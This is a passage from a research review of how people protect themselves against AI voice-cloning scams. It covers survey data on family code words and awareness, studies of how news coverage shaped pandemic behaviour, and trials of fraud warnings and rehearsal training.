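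At most 27% of the 74% who approved of having a safe word actually had one. Part of the reason may be that a safe word has to be agreed with someone else, and 67% had never discussed AI scams with relatives or friends.

In March 2026, Malwarebytes, which sells scam protection, surveyed 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Its report, *Face Value* (2026), found that 81% worried about someone stealing their family's likeness, and 18% had created a family code word. A SecurityBrief UK news report on the same survey gives 13% for code words and does not explain the difference. *Face Value* also found that 67% worried about someone cloning their voice, and 19% had turned off their voicemail recording.

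Roughly one household in five is a reasonable estimate, but it probably overstates how many are protected, because both surveys relied on self-reports and would count words that people had since forgotten.

### Who has heard of voice cloning?

Estimates of awareness are even less reliable. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* quotes a survey by Starling Bank without giving its date or sample. In that survey, 46% of UK adults did not know that voice-cloning scams exist, about a third knew the warning signs, and 28% had been targets. Anyone who reports being a target must know about the scams, so the targets all belong to the other 54%. More than half of the people who knew about the scams would then have been targets, which is hard to believe.

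Other commercial surveys also report high exposure. In Malwarebytes' sample, 16% said they had received a call within the past year in the cloned voice of someone they knew, and 34% of CybSafe's 2025 respondents said they had experienced deepfake scam calls. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, is a better check. The poll surveyed 1,133 American adults in February 2026, drawn from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, with a margin of error of 4 points. Among people who encounter scam attempts, 21% of those aged 60 or over and 6% of those under 30 had encountered one in which someone impersonated a friend or relative. These figures include impersonation by text and by people imitating a voice, so cloned voices can account for only part of them.

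The commercial figures may reflect how easily people who have read about voice cloning decide that a strange call was a clone. CommBank's finding that 42% of Australians said they were familiar with deepfake scams is a more useful measure of awareness because its sample and date are known.

### Controls on children's chatbots

There also doesn't seem to be a sound figure for how many parents use the controls on chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,458 American parents of teenagers whether their teen used chatbots and whether they talked about it. It found that about half of the parents thought their teen used chatbots, whereas 64% of teenagers said they did. Parents who don't know that their child uses a chatbot are unlikely to have switched on its controls.

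For *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026), SSRS surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 on behalf of the children's media charity Common Sense Media. Nearly half said they had never talked with their parents about AI safety. Some may have forgotten such conversations, so the true share could be somewhat lower.

### Precautions against fraud in general

Most private precautions against AI scams are old advice about fraud, for which the figures are better. In AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud*, a survey of 1,696 US adults by the American organisation for people over 50, knowledge was high. For example, 82% recognised that a request to settle an urgent financial matter with gift cards is a common scam. Uptake depended heavily on the precaution:

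- 85% locked their phones, tablets and computers with a passcode, face or fingerprint.
- About 70% used protective tools such as antivirus software or a call blocker.
- About 35% used distinctly different passwords for every account.

A phone lock is easy to set up, and the phone then prompts its owner every time, whereas separate passwords take new effort for each account. This fits Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that fear appeals work better for actions people take once. But 21% still answered calls from strangers at least half the time, which gives a caller using a cloned voice a chance to deceive them.

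People report fraud to the authorities even less often than they guard against it. In AARP's survey, 25% of victims had told local police and 14% had told the FBI or the FTC. AP-NORC found similar rates, 28% for state or local authorities and 15% for federal law enforcement. CybSafe's respondents said they had reported 91% of incidents, mostly to banks and card companies. That figure is higher partly because it counts reports to anyone, but the gap is also a reason to treat CybSafe's other self-reports with care.

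### What people do when a scam arrives

The closest figure for hanging up and ringing back comes from CybSafe's 2025 survey, in which 41% said they always or very often contact the sender of a suspicious message before clicking a link. The match is loose, because someone who replies to the message itself may be contacting the scammer.

People also tend to overrate their ability to spot fakes. Of CommBank's respondents, 89% were at least somewhat confident that they could spot an AI-generated scam. When the bank tested them on real and AI-generated images, they were right 42% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. The test used still images rather than phone calls, but the result supports Age UK's advice not to rely on spotting fakes.

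CommBank's *A simple conversation could help stop a scam, new CBA research says* (2026) reports another survey, in which 84% of Australians thought it worthwhile to talk to a loved one about scams. Yet CommBank's *Spotting a scam is only half the battle, new research reveals* found that only 4.7% of victims aged 65 and over had spoken to anyone before they realised it was a scam. This figure understates how common the precaution is, because it excludes people who avoided becoming victims by talking to someone first. Among victims of all ages who never told anyone, 34% were embarrassed, 33% thought it unnecessary and 31% believed they could handle it themselves.

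Researchers at Rush University Medical Center in the United States staged a scam instead of relying on self-reports. According to Scimex's *How vulnerable are older people to online scams?*, they posed as a fictitious government agency and contacted 644 participants in a study of ageing (average age 85.6) about a possible leak of their personal details.

| Response to the mock scam | Share | People (approx.) |
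|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 68.5% | 441 |
| Engaged, but sceptically | 15.1% | 97 |
| Engaged without scepticism | 16.4% | 106 |

Some of the people who fell for the scam had no cognitive impairment. The experiment shows what people do when they don't know they are being studied, which no questionnaire can. But the 68.5% who didn't respond can't be taken as a measure of uptake, because they include both people who recognised the scam and people who simply didn't bother to reply. People who simply didn't bother may be in more danger from a call that imitates a grandchild's voice, which is much harder to ignore than a message from an unfamiliar agency.

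## Does news coverage change what people do, and does local news do more?

People who follow the news about scams may be more likely to have a code word, but as with Du's survey of students, the link alone wouldn't show what caused it. Researchers could isolate the effect of coverage during the COVID-19 pandemic because phones recorded where people went, and some people received more coverage for reasons unrelated to how worried they were, such as which newspaper they had subscribed to the year before. No comparable study of AI coverage seems to exist, so the pandemic is the best available guide.

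### Swedish newspapers and the advice to work from home

Sweden never imposed a lockdown, but from 16 March 2020 its Public Health Agency asked people to work from home if they could. In *Media Coverage and Pandemic Behaviour*, Garz and Zhuang (2022) tested whether newspaper coverage made people more likely to comply. They collected about 191,000 articles that mentioned the virus, published between 16 March and the end of 2020. Their analysis covers 110 of Sweden's 123 subscription newspapers. About 64% of Swedes read a newspaper regularly. The average paper serves only seven municipalities, so neighbouring towns often receive different news.

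For each municipality and day, Garz and Zhuang calculated exposure by taking each newspaper in turn and adding up the results:

exposure = sum of (COVID articles in the paper that day × share of households that subscribe to it)

Suppose 40% of a town's households subscribe to a newspaper with 10 COVID articles and 20% subscribe to another with 5. The town's exposure is 0.40 × 10 + 0.20 × 5 = 5 articles per household. Swedish subscriptions usually run for a year, and households had chosen theirs by the end of 2019, before any Swedish newspaper had mentioned the virus. A frightened household therefore couldn't raise this measure by seeking out more news.

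Google's location records supplied the behaviour. They show how far workplace visits and time at home on each day differed from their usual level in January and early February 2020. Garz and Zhuang kept only normal workdays and estimated this equation, in which m stands for the municipality and t for the day:

mobility(m,t) = β × exposure(m,t) + δ × excess deaths(m,t) + other controls(m,t) + municipality effect(m) + day effect(t) + error(m,t)

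| Term | What it captures | Why the equation needs it |
|---|---|---|
| β | The change in mobility for each extra article per household | It is the effect of coverage |
| Excess deaths | The latest published count of local deaths above the 2015–2019 average, with δ as their effect | People may stay at home because neighbours are dying, whatever the papers print |
| Other controls | Rain, temperature, whether papers came out that day, and how many articles of all kinds they carried | Rain changes people's plans, and a thicker paper has room for more COVID articles |
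| Municipality effect | Whatever stays the same about a place, such as its size and industries | Some places have more office jobs than others |
| Day effect | Whatever affects the whole country on one day | A national announcement can change coverage and behaviour everywhere |
| Error | Everything else | No equation explains every trip |

Because the model includes municipality and day effects, it estimates β by comparing changes between places. If exposure on a Tuesday rises by three articles in one town and by one in another, and β is −0.16, workplace visits should fall by 0.32 percentage points more in the first town.

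The estimate was −0.16. In a town with 10,000 workplace visits on a normal day before the pandemic, one more article per household meant about 16 fewer visits (95% confidence interval 6 to 26). Time at home rose by 0.05 percentage points, which is 25 seconds a day for someone who used to spend 14 hours a day at home.

These effects are small. Average exposure was 4.2 articles a day, and workplace visits were 19% below normal. Multiplying 4.2 by 0.16 gives 0.67 percentage points, so local differences in newspaper coverage would account for about 67 of the 1,900 visits the town lost each day. The news may have contributed more than this, because the day effect removes anything that reached the whole country at once, including national television. The study therefore can't show how Swedes would have behaved with no news.

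Visits to shops and leisure venues also fell when coverage rose, by 0.23 percentage points per article, but Garz and Zhuang found no reliable effect for grocery shops, parks or public transport. People seem to have cut the trips they could most easily do without.

### Did the newspapers cause it?

Local newspapers and their readers may react to the same events. An outbreak in a care home could lead to more coverage and keep people home from work before any death appeared in the statistics. Garz and Zhuang therefore looked at places too small to influence what a newspaper prints. In Karlsborg, for example, 48% of households take *Skaraborgs Allehanda*, but they make up only 8% of its subscribers, so its editors are unlikely to plan their coverage around them. In the 243 municipalities that each supplied less than a tenth of any newspaper's readers, the effect on workplace visits was −0.18,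 almost the same as in the full sample, which is good evidence that the coverage itself affected visits.

They also used deaths elsewhere as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes coverage but should affect behaviour only through coverage. A newspaper prints more about the virus when people die in the towns where most of its subscribers live, and subscribers in its other towns receive the extra articles too.

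Suppose that a paper has 60% of its subscribers in a city with five excess deaths and 40% in a small town with none. Its average, weighted by subscribers, is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3. If half the households in the small town take the paper, the town's value is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. (Garz and Zhuang also adjusted for the days on which papers came out.) Each additional unit of this measure went with 1.34 more articles per household and a fall of 1.46 percentage points in workplace visits. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of an article:

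−1.46 ÷ 1.34 ≈ −1.09

That is seven times the first estimate, and the corresponding effect on time at home is 16 times as large. If the larger estimate for workplace visits applied to all coverage, newspapers would account for nearly a quarter of the fall in those visits.

Garz and Zhuang attribute the difference to local relevance. Readers probably care more about an article prompted by deaths in their newspaper's own area than about the average article on the virus. To test this, they sorted articles by the nearest place mentioned. Articles that named the reader's own municipality had a larger effect than articles about more distant places. But none of the effects on workplace visits in their chart is larger in size than about −0.4, so local place names alone can't explain an effect of −1.09.

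Deaths in a neighbouring town may also keep people at home even if newspapers don't report them, because people hear about them from colleagues and relatives. The results held when Garz and Zhuang controlled for deaths and infections across the whole commuting area, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The estimate of −1.09 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.0 to −0.2. The study supports the claim that local stories have a larger effect, but doesn't establish that the effect is seven times as large.

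### Prominence and advice

More prominent articles had larger effects. The figures below, from the first method, are percentage-point changes for one more article per household.

| Type of COVID article | Workplace visits | Time at home |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.16 | +0.05 |
| COVID in the headline | −0.27 | +0.06 |
| On the front page | −0.33 | +0.28 |

The difference between front-page and average articles is clear for time at home, but for workplace visits the margins of error overlap. Some of the front page's apparent effect may also come from articles inside the paper, since newspapers that put the virus on the front page usually cover it more inside too, and Garz and Zhuang did not control for the rest of the COVID coverage.

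The instrumental-variable estimates are far larger, including a fall of 24 percentage points for each article with COVID in the headline. One article can't realistically have that effect, because the whole average fall was 19 points. The method divides the same change in behaviour by the number of extra articles of each type, so rarer types automatically appear more powerful, and these estimates don't support the claim that prominent articles have more effect.

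The advice in the articles also mattered. Articles that mentioned working from home had three to four times the effect of those that didn't. To measure other advice, Garz and Zhuang compiled a list of instructions from the Public Health Agency's press releases, such as "Keep your distance", and calculated the share of each article made up of such phrases. The articles with the largest share of instructions had the largest effects on workplace visits and time at home. However, newspapers may print more advice when their region receives stricter guidance, so readers may be responding to the guidance rather than the articles. Experiments that add advice to an otherwise identical message avoid this problem.

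Each article that mentioned crisis managers, such as the prime minister or the Public Health Agency, reduced workplace visits by 0.35 percentage points. Articles that mentioned professors, virologists or other medical experts had no detectable effect on those visits. Garz and Zhuang suggest that language explains the difference, since the articles about crisis managers used common words more often and gave more instructions. The two types of article had similar effects on time at home, which is one reason not to conclude that experts make poor messengers.

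### Opinion pieces and fatigue

Factual reports had a detectable effect on behaviour, but opinion pieces did not. In surveys of Swedes that Garz and Zhuang cite, 43% had fairly or very high confidence in their local newspaper's coverage of the pandemic, but only 22% had that much confidence in journalists' commentary on it. The comparison of effects is weak because opinion pieces made up only about 3% of the coverage, so a modest effect from them could easily have gone unnoticed.

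Readers might also have tired of the subject, as many people in CybSafe's surveys said they had of security advice. Garz and Zhuang tested for this by adding the square of exposure to their equation, which allows the effect of each additional article to shrink. They found no sign of fatigue with the first method. With the instrumental variable, the effect weakened as coverage grew, but it reversed only above 19 articles a day for workplace visits and 26 for time at home. Average exposure was 4.2, so few towns can have reached those levels often. However, the test covers only the number of articles on a single day, and readers could still tire of a subject over several months.

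The version published in *Health Economics*, *Media coverage and pandemic behavior* (Garz and Zhuang, 2024), reaches the same main conclusions. FREE Network's account of this work, *Media Coverage and Pandemic Behaviour* (2023), sensibly recommends simple, explicit and locally relevant messages. But *Researchers illustrate the media's power to affect behavioral change during COVID-19* (Nilsson, 2023) goes further than the evidence when it claims that coverage also led more people to wash their hands and wear masks, because Google's location records contain no information about either.

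### City television in the countryside

Sullivan County and Delaware County are neighbours in upstate New York. Sullivan gets its local television news from New York City, and Delaware gets its from Binghamton, a city of 45,000. When COVID-19 overwhelmed New York City in spring 2020, people in Sullivan could watch it happen on their local news.

Kim, Shepherd and Clinton (2020), in *The effect of big-city news on rural America during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used such differences as a natural experiment. They matched 771 rural counties to compare similar places in different television markets, the areas where people receive the same local stations. They used phone data to measure the share of each county's residents who stayed at home in the first week of April, according to a summary by The Journalist's Resource. They also surveyed 9,081 people in 705 of the counties about their precautions,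 their worries and the news they followed.

Rural people were more likely to keep their distance if their television market had been hit harder by the virus. Those in the 25 largest markets were also more likely than those outside the top 100 to say they wore a mask outside and left home only to buy food.

The survey helps to show that television was responsible, because the differences appeared only among people who preferred to watch local news. If people near New York had stayed at home because they had friends there, or because visitors might bring the virus, those who preferred other news should have done so too. This is persuasive but not conclusive, since people who prefer local news may be older or more attached to their area, and might react more strongly to an outbreak however they heard of it. The survey also included only white respondents, because the team wanted to avoid differences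 due to race and ethnicity.

The effects were at most half the size of the differences between supporters of the two main parties, so people's politics predicted their precautions better than their television market did. An effect of that size may still be useful to a charity planning a campaign, because the charity can give a newsroom a story but can't change how the audience votes.

Kim and colleagues' results complicate the Swedish finding about local stories. The rural viewers reacted to events in a city where they didn't live, and many faced little immediate danger. This also matters for messages to people with no personal stake in AI risk. The viewers' news was local in that it came from their usual station. SNPA's *For many rural residents in U.S., local news media mostly don't cover* reports a Pew survey in which 57% of rural Americans say their local news mostly covers somewhere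 else.

Familiarity and trust may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of nearness. The Journalist's Resource cites a Reuters Institute report that found more Americans turned to local television for coronavirus information than to any other medium. But local stations do not always focus on local matters. Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain, whose work the same article summarises, studied stations that the broadcaster Sinclair bought in 2017. For the rest of that year, these stations gave 25% more time to national politics than the average station in the study, at the expense of local politics.

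### Coverage that discourages precautions

News can also persuade people to abandon a precaution. In February and early March 2020, several hosts on Fox News, the leading American cable news channel, played down the coronavirus. On 13 March, the day President Trump declared a national emergency, one of them said it was "the safest time to fly" because airport terminals were empty.

People who choose to watch Fox News differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups would show little about the channel's effect. Two research teams used channel numbers instead. After Fox News launched in 1996, local cable companies added it to their existing line-ups, usually in place of another channel, so its number was low in some places and high in others for reasons that had little to do with local politics. People watch a channel less when its number is high, because it takes more effort to reach.

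In *The safest time to fly*, Ananyev, Poyker and Tian (2021) combined Fox's 2005 channel numbers with location data from 15 to 17 million smartphones. They used 2005 numbers because Fox later lobbied for better positions. Before the emergency, travel had changed by similar amounts regardless of Fox's position in the line-up. Once the emergency began, travel fell everywhere, but less where Fox was easier to find.

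Travel fell by about one percentage point more where Fox was on channel 40 instead of channel 10. The total reduction ranged from 13% in Nevada to 59% in the District of Columbia, so one point is about 8% of Nevada's reduction and 2% of the District's. Yet the same difference in channel position cuts Fox viewing by an average of only five minutes per person per week. That average includes people who never watch Fox, so the change among viewers must have been larger.

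Simonov, Sacher and colleagues (2020) estimated in *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* that 10% more viewing of Fox lowered the share of people who stayed at home by 1.3 percentage points. Their estimates of the persuasion rate run from 11.9% to 25.7%, which means that of every 100 people whom Fox reached and who would otherwise have stayed at home, about 12 to 26 went out because of it.

The two teams agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. A typical difference in channel position (one standard deviation) changed the share of people staying at home by about 1.3 percentage points in Simonov and colleagues' data, but by only 0.1 in Ananyev and colleagues'. Their definitions of staying at home differ enough to explain at least some of the gap. Ananyev and colleagues used Facebook data that counted people as staying at home if they remained within the same 10 km by 10 km square,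 so someone could visit a crowded bar nearby and still be counted.

Fox's coverage could have weakened two of the beliefs in Rogers's protection motivation theory. Sean Hannity compared about 30 deaths from the virus with 26 shootings in Chicago over one weekend, which made the threat sound ordinary. Laura Ingraham questioned whether social distancing worked, which could have weakened viewers' belief that the precaution was effective (response efficacy). But years of watching Fox might also have made people distrust experts, regardless of what its hosts said about the virus.

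Ananyev and colleagues favour the pandemic coverage as the explanation, because their estimate hardly changed when they controlled for how counties had voted in 2012 and 2016. But votes are only a rough guide to distrust of experts, and Simonov and colleagues conclude that they can't identify the mechanism from their own data. They cite a study by Bursztyn and colleagues that compared viewers of two Fox programmes with different coverage of the virus. This study comes closer to isolating the effect of the coverage, because both audiences watched the same channel, but it relied on about 1,000 people's own reports of their distancing.

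CNN conveyed health experts' warnings, but neither team found that it had a reliable effect on distancing. Simonov and colleagues' estimate for CNN is too imprecise to show that the warnings failed. Studies of American cable television therefore give clearer evidence that coverage lowers uptake than that it raises it. Coverage could also lower uptake of advice about cloned voices if a popular presenter told viewers that the danger was hype.

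### Does nearness itself matter?

Nearby dangers usually pose more risk to people and get more coverage. In the summer of 2016, mosquitoes in Miami began spreading the Zika virus, which can cause birth defects. Kenneth Winneg and colleagues compared Floridians with other Americans and found that Floridians were more likely to report taking precautions. But in Florida, the virus had come closer, the risk had grown and news coverage had increased, all at the same time. People may have put on insect repellent only because local mosquitoes had become dangerous, so the comparison can't show what a local angle adds to a message.

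Megan Mullin and Katy Hansen showed Americans different versions of an invented news story about failing infrastructure. Readers who received more local detail were more supportive of spending on prevention. The version they read did not affect the condition of their own pipes and bridges, so the story must have made the difference. However, the more detailed version was also longer and may have worked because it explained the problem better, and the experiment measured only stated support.

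Climate researchers have studied nearness most thoroughly. They use the term psychological distance for how remote something feels in place and time, how different its victims seem from oneself, and how uncertain it is. Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found in a British survey that people who felt closer to climate change were generally more concerned about it. Yet people who expected serious harm in distant developing countries were also more prepared to reduce their energy use. In a later experiment by Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues, describing the effects of climate change as nearer to readers made the problem feel closer but did not increase their support for action.

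One reason for such mixed results is that local examples are often less alarming. A British reader may find a flooded high street more familiar than a submerged island nation, but also much less serious. Replacing the island with the high street makes the reader feel more vulnerable but makes the threat seem less severe, and the two effects may cancel out. Researchers could avoid this by describing the same flood in both versions and changing only the name of the town.

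Many readers may also already think that climate change is happening here and now, and such readers have little reason to respond to a message that tells them so. Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that researchers had overestimated how psychologically distant climate change seems to people.

The effect of local news also depends on the recommended action. Someone who stays at home during an outbreak lowers their own chance of infection, so a case in the next street gives them a good reason to act. But a household that cuts its emissions does not noticeably lower its own risk of flooding, even if there has been a flood nearby. Climate messages mostly recommend precautions like this, which work only if many people take them. A local example can make the danger feel nearer without making these precautions seem more effective.

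*National or local infodemic?*, a study of Italian television during the pandemic, found that audiences for both local and national news responded to conditions outside their own region but not to conditions within it. In a national emergency, people may turn to local news to learn about dangers that could reach them from elsewhere.

### What is local about harm from AI?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies how near the same AI harm is to readers and measures what they do. The pandemic studies are a better guide to some AI harms than to others.

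When someone in the next town catches a virus, the reader's own risk has probably risen because the virus is closer. A cloned-voice scam call to someone in that town hardly changes the reader's risk, because the caller could be anywhere and can ring any number. A national count of these scams would therefore be more informative than one local case.

A local case might still persuade people. Residents of Martinez may find it easier than people in another state to imagine receiving a call like Del Mastro's, and may stop thinking of such fraud as something that happens elsewhere. Local details can also be useful. If scammers have begun to copy the local accent or mention a nearby hospital, reporting this teaches people that familiar speech and local knowledge don't prove who is calling. That information would be useful anywhere, so a test of whether a local setting makes a difference would have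 to compare two versions of a story that include the same details and differ only in the place.

A breach of a local service gives people a better reason to care where it happened. If criminals use AI to break into a council's computers, the residents whose records they steal are at greater risk than people elsewhere. Those residents can change their passwords and watch for calls that quote their tax details. However, outsiders often can't tell whether AI helped the intruders, and the precautions are the same either way.

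Data centres, the buildings that house the computers that run AI, take up land, use electricity and often need water for cooling. Nearby residents can see what they might gain or lose and can speak at a planning meeting. That makes data centres an obvious subject for local news, but residents' concerns may have little to do with the dangers of highly capable AI. For example, a resident who objects to the noise might be satisfied if the company built the data centre 50 miles away.

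## Does it help to tell people exactly what to do?

In 1965, the psychologists Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones published an experiment that tested the effects of fear and specific instructions. They gave Yale University students either a frightening or a milder version of a booklet urging them to get a free tetanus injection at the campus health centre. Within each group, some also received specific instructions: a map showing the health centre, the times when it gave injections, and a request to look through their weekly schedule for a time to go.

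About 28% of the students who received instructions got the injection, compared with 3% of those who did not. The more frightening booklet strengthened students' intention to get the injection but had no clear effect on either figure. Another group received the instructions without the account of the disease, and none of them got the injection, so people seem to have needed a reason to act before the instructions could help.

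The students were in their final year, so most probably knew where the health centre was. This suggests the instructions worked mainly by getting them to choose a time, although the experiment did not test the map, the opening hours and the planning separately. The groups were small, so the true gain could be well above or below 25 percentage points.

Agreeing a code word is like getting an injection, because people do it once, in advance, at a time they choose. A charity could apply the Yale result by asking parents to name the next meal when the whole family will be together and to bring up the code word then. Hanging up on a caller using a cloned voice is different because the caller chooses the moment, which may come months after the advice.

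### What a warning should contain

In 1990, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed studies of public warnings about floods, storms, chemical leaks and other dangers, and concluded that a warning should cover who is sending it, what the hazard is and what it could do, where it is, when it will strike, and what people should do. Jeannette Sutton, Michele Wood and colleagues have since applied this list to mobile phone alerts, which have room for only a few sentences.

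Many scam alerts contain few specific instructions. The table shows a rewrite of this invented but typical alert: "AI voice scams are on the rise. Residents should remain vigilant and take steps to protect themselves."

| Element | In the vague alert | In a rewritten alert |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Missing | "Millbrook Police:" |
| Hazard and consequences | "AI voice scams" | "Callers are imitating people's children, probably with AI, and demanding money. Two families have lost $9,000." |
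| Location | "Residents" | "They can ring any phone, in Millbrook or elsewhere." |
| Time | "On the rise" | "The calls began on Monday and are continuing." |
| What to do during a call | "Remain vigilant" | "If a caller wants money for a relative in trouble, hang up, even if he forbids it. Ring your relative on the number you already have. If nobody answers, ring someone else in the family. Pay nothing until you have reached them." |
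| What to do beforehand | "Take steps to protect themselves" | "At dinner tonight, agree a word that no outsider could guess." |

Location matters less here than in a flood warning because moving away does not reduce the danger. The delay between the warning and the danger matters more, since people usually receive a tornado warning shortly before they need to take shelter, whereas someone who reads this alert may not get such a call until next year. A message that meets Mileti and Sorensen's standard can therefore still fail if people don't notice it or don't remember it when the call comes.

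### A bank tells its clients to hang up

The Danish bank Spar Nord gave its clients advice much like that in the rewritten alert. In September 2020 it sent clients over 40 a message through its online banking portal, warning that criminals were phoning customers and posing as the police or the tax authorities. It told them to hang up immediately if they were asked for personal information, such as the code to their national digital login, and to call the bank on the number provided.

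*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) tested whether the message reduced fraud. The study used 247 fraud cases from the six months before the message and the six months after, and a sample of 1,200 other clients. The advice was relevant because criminals obtained login details by phone in 149 of the cases (60%). If the message had worked, the risk of fraud should have fallen among clients who received it relative to those who did not.

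None of the models showed a significant effect. In the raw figures, fraud rose more among clients over 40 than among younger ones after the message went out.

This result is discouraging, but the advice may still help. Many clients may never have read the message. One test, which compared people just above and below the age limit, included only 37 fraud cases, too few to detect a moderate fall in fraud. The published coefficients are also hard to interpret. The starting value in the simplest model should be the risk of fraud among unwarned clients before the message. It is listed as 1.00, or 100%, even though fraud at the bank is rare.

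An anti-fraud expert at the bank pointed out another difficulty with banks' warnings not to trust callers who claim to be from the bank. Customers who accept the warning because it comes from the bank may also trust a criminal who uses the bank's name.

### Warnings to past victims

People are harder pressed to overlook a warning when someone delivers it to them personally. Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes an experiment by Susanne Scheibe and colleagues, published in 2014, on people who had already fallen for telemarketing scams. There were 895 of them, according to Jensen and colleagues. Elderly volunteers at a call centre run by AARP rang them and held one of three conversations:

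- a warning about the type of scam that the researchers planned to imitate later;
- a warning about a different type of scam;
- a chat about television, with no warning.

Two or four weeks later, a research assistant called participants with a mock scam, telling them that they qualified for a federal grant and that a company would charge $279 to help them apply. The assistant asked only whether they would accept a package containing information and an invoice, whereas a real fraudster would have asked for a bank account number.

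Both warnings made people less likely to accept without reservation. The warning about the same scam led more people to refuse outright, but only at the two-week mark. The warning about a different scam still had an effect after four weeks, so some protection carried over from one scam to another. But it mainly increased sceptical acceptance, in which people voiced doubts and took the package anyway. Similarly, a warning about fake kidnappings might make someone warier of a deepfake investment advert without stopping them from investing.

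An earlier AARP study, which Jensen and colleagues summarise, reached 119 people whose names were on scammers' call lists seized by the FBI. A warning from a trained volunteer made them less susceptible to a fraudulent sales pitch. But the pitch came within five days of the warning, and people would have to remember it for much longer to resist most real scams.

The strongest evidence on behaviour comes from *Calling all fraud fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial conducted with the US Postal Inspection Service among 2,253 victims of mail fraud. Mailed warnings reduced the share who responded to another mail scam over the next four months by five percentage points. The reported p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 9.5 points, so the benefit may be small.

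*A fraud awareness mail campaign* appears to describe how the same trial worked. The inspectors sent one group a letter telling them that they had paid money to a mail scam, that other scammers might target them, and how to recognise such mail. They sent another group the same letter and five further mailings, two weeks apart. The inspectors then checked who was still responding to scams by looking at the return addresses on mail they had stopped on its way to scammers, rather than relying on self-reports.

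Two differences may explain why these letters worked when the Danish bank's message did not. The inspectors could point to a mistake each recipient had already made, which is harder to dismiss than a general notice. Past victims also respond to scams far more often than ordinary bank clients lose money to them, so a trial can more easily detect a reduction among past victims.

### Remembering the advice in time

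Many people who lose money to scams already know about them. Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020), in *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, cite a Japanese police survey in which 70.7% of scam victims had known about the scammers' method. Yet 67.4% had not considered at the time that they might be dealing with a scam.

Daiku and colleagues investigated how this could happen in an online experiment, with 162 people in the final analysis. Participants first read about several psychological phenomena. For half of them, these included an invented "black background effect", by which con artists supposedly use white letters on black to make readers gullible. Everyone then saw an advertisement for bottled water in white letters on a black background. Some were told to read it carefully. Others had to do sums while they read, such as deciding whether 56 − 17 is larger than 8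 × 5. The table shows how manipulative they found the advertiser, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| How people read the advertisement | Warned | Not warned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully | 5.01 | 4.20 | 0.81 |
| While doing sums | 4.47 | 4.35 | 0.12 |

The warning made careful readers more suspicious but did almost nothing for distracted ones. Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the results well, because 96% of those warned later recognised the name of the effect in a list, and about 65% could describe it as something to watch out for. Those who could describe it were no more suspicious than the rest. Suspicion depended more on whether people had thought of the warning while looking at the advertisement.

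A man who plays the sound of a crying daughter and keeps giving orders probably distracts a parent far more than a few sums would. But the experiment measured opinions of a bottled-water advertisement, and its participants weren't frightened or at risk of losing money.

Even a warning at the moment of payment may not stop people from paying a scammer. *Mental States* reports interviews with scam victims, about half of whom had seen a warning from the payment platform as they paid, and about a third of all the victims skipped it. Some thought it was a general notice that did not apply to them, or a platform error, and 12% asked the scammer about it. These interviews can't show how often such warnings work, because people who heeded one and kept their money would not be among the victims.

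These results suggest that advice should start from something people will notice even if they don't suspect a scam. A mother who believes her daughter is in danger can still follow "If anyone asks you for money by phone, hang up and ring back", whereas "If you think a call is a scam, hang up" doesn't help her. This wording is a reasonable inference from the research, but it hasn't been proven to work. The Danish bank also linked its advice to a specific request, for a login code, and found no detectable benefit.

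### Practising the response

Rehearsal might make the right response easier to recall. In *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*, Bird and Mazer (2026) tested this with 27,162 mobile money users in Uganda. Some played an audio game by pressing keys on an ordinary phone. They followed a couple with a small business through several scams, including a call from someone pretending to work for the mobile money company, making choices under time pressure and hearing the consequences. The game taught one routine for every scam: stop, check through a trusted channel, and act by refusing, ending the call or reporting it.

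Six to nine months later, trained users were losing 20% less money to fraud. Bird and Mazer also texted people advice on preventing fraud. Among untrained people, the texts raised a combined score for knowledge, attitudes and practices by only 0.026 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. Trained people who received the texts filed more fraud complaints with Uganda's regulator, but untrained people who received them did not.

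This is the best evidence that explicit advice sometimes needs to be paired with practice, but it comes from a two-page policy brief by the people who ran the trial. The brief reports a 67% increase in fraud complaints, whereas a rise of 0.36 percentage points from a base of 0.7% is about 51%. The 67% may refer to complaints and the 51% to the people who made them.

Training at work has produced weaker results. In a study published in 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. The emails imitated messages that criminals use to steal passwords. Employees who clicked saw training material straight away, unless they were in the comparison group. The trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower. Having recently completed the employer's compulsory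 annual course made no significant difference.

Most employees spent very little time on the training page, so the study tested the effect of offering training to busy employees more than the effect of practising. Families who receive a leaflet about code words may also spend little time on it.

Other studies looked at what people retain from training. *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams* (2021) reports that four and a half minutes of training improved people's ability to recognise fraudulent messages, without making them distrust real ones. Learning about fake messages from the US Social Security Administration also helped people to spot fake messages from Amazon. But the benefit faded, and it did not extend from one channel to another, such as from email to letters or texts, which is a reason to teach people about cloned voices through a practice phone call instead of an email.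 In Burke and colleagues' experiment on investment fraud, summarised by Jensen and colleagues, the effect of a short video or text also faded, but it lasted at least six months if people received a reminder after three.

AI can also play the scammer in a rehearsal. For *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 144 older adults in China into four groups. One group chatted with a language model playing a fraudster, and another tried to dissuade a model playing a potential victim. A third group read a scam conversation without taking part. The fourth only read educational material, which the other groups could also use.

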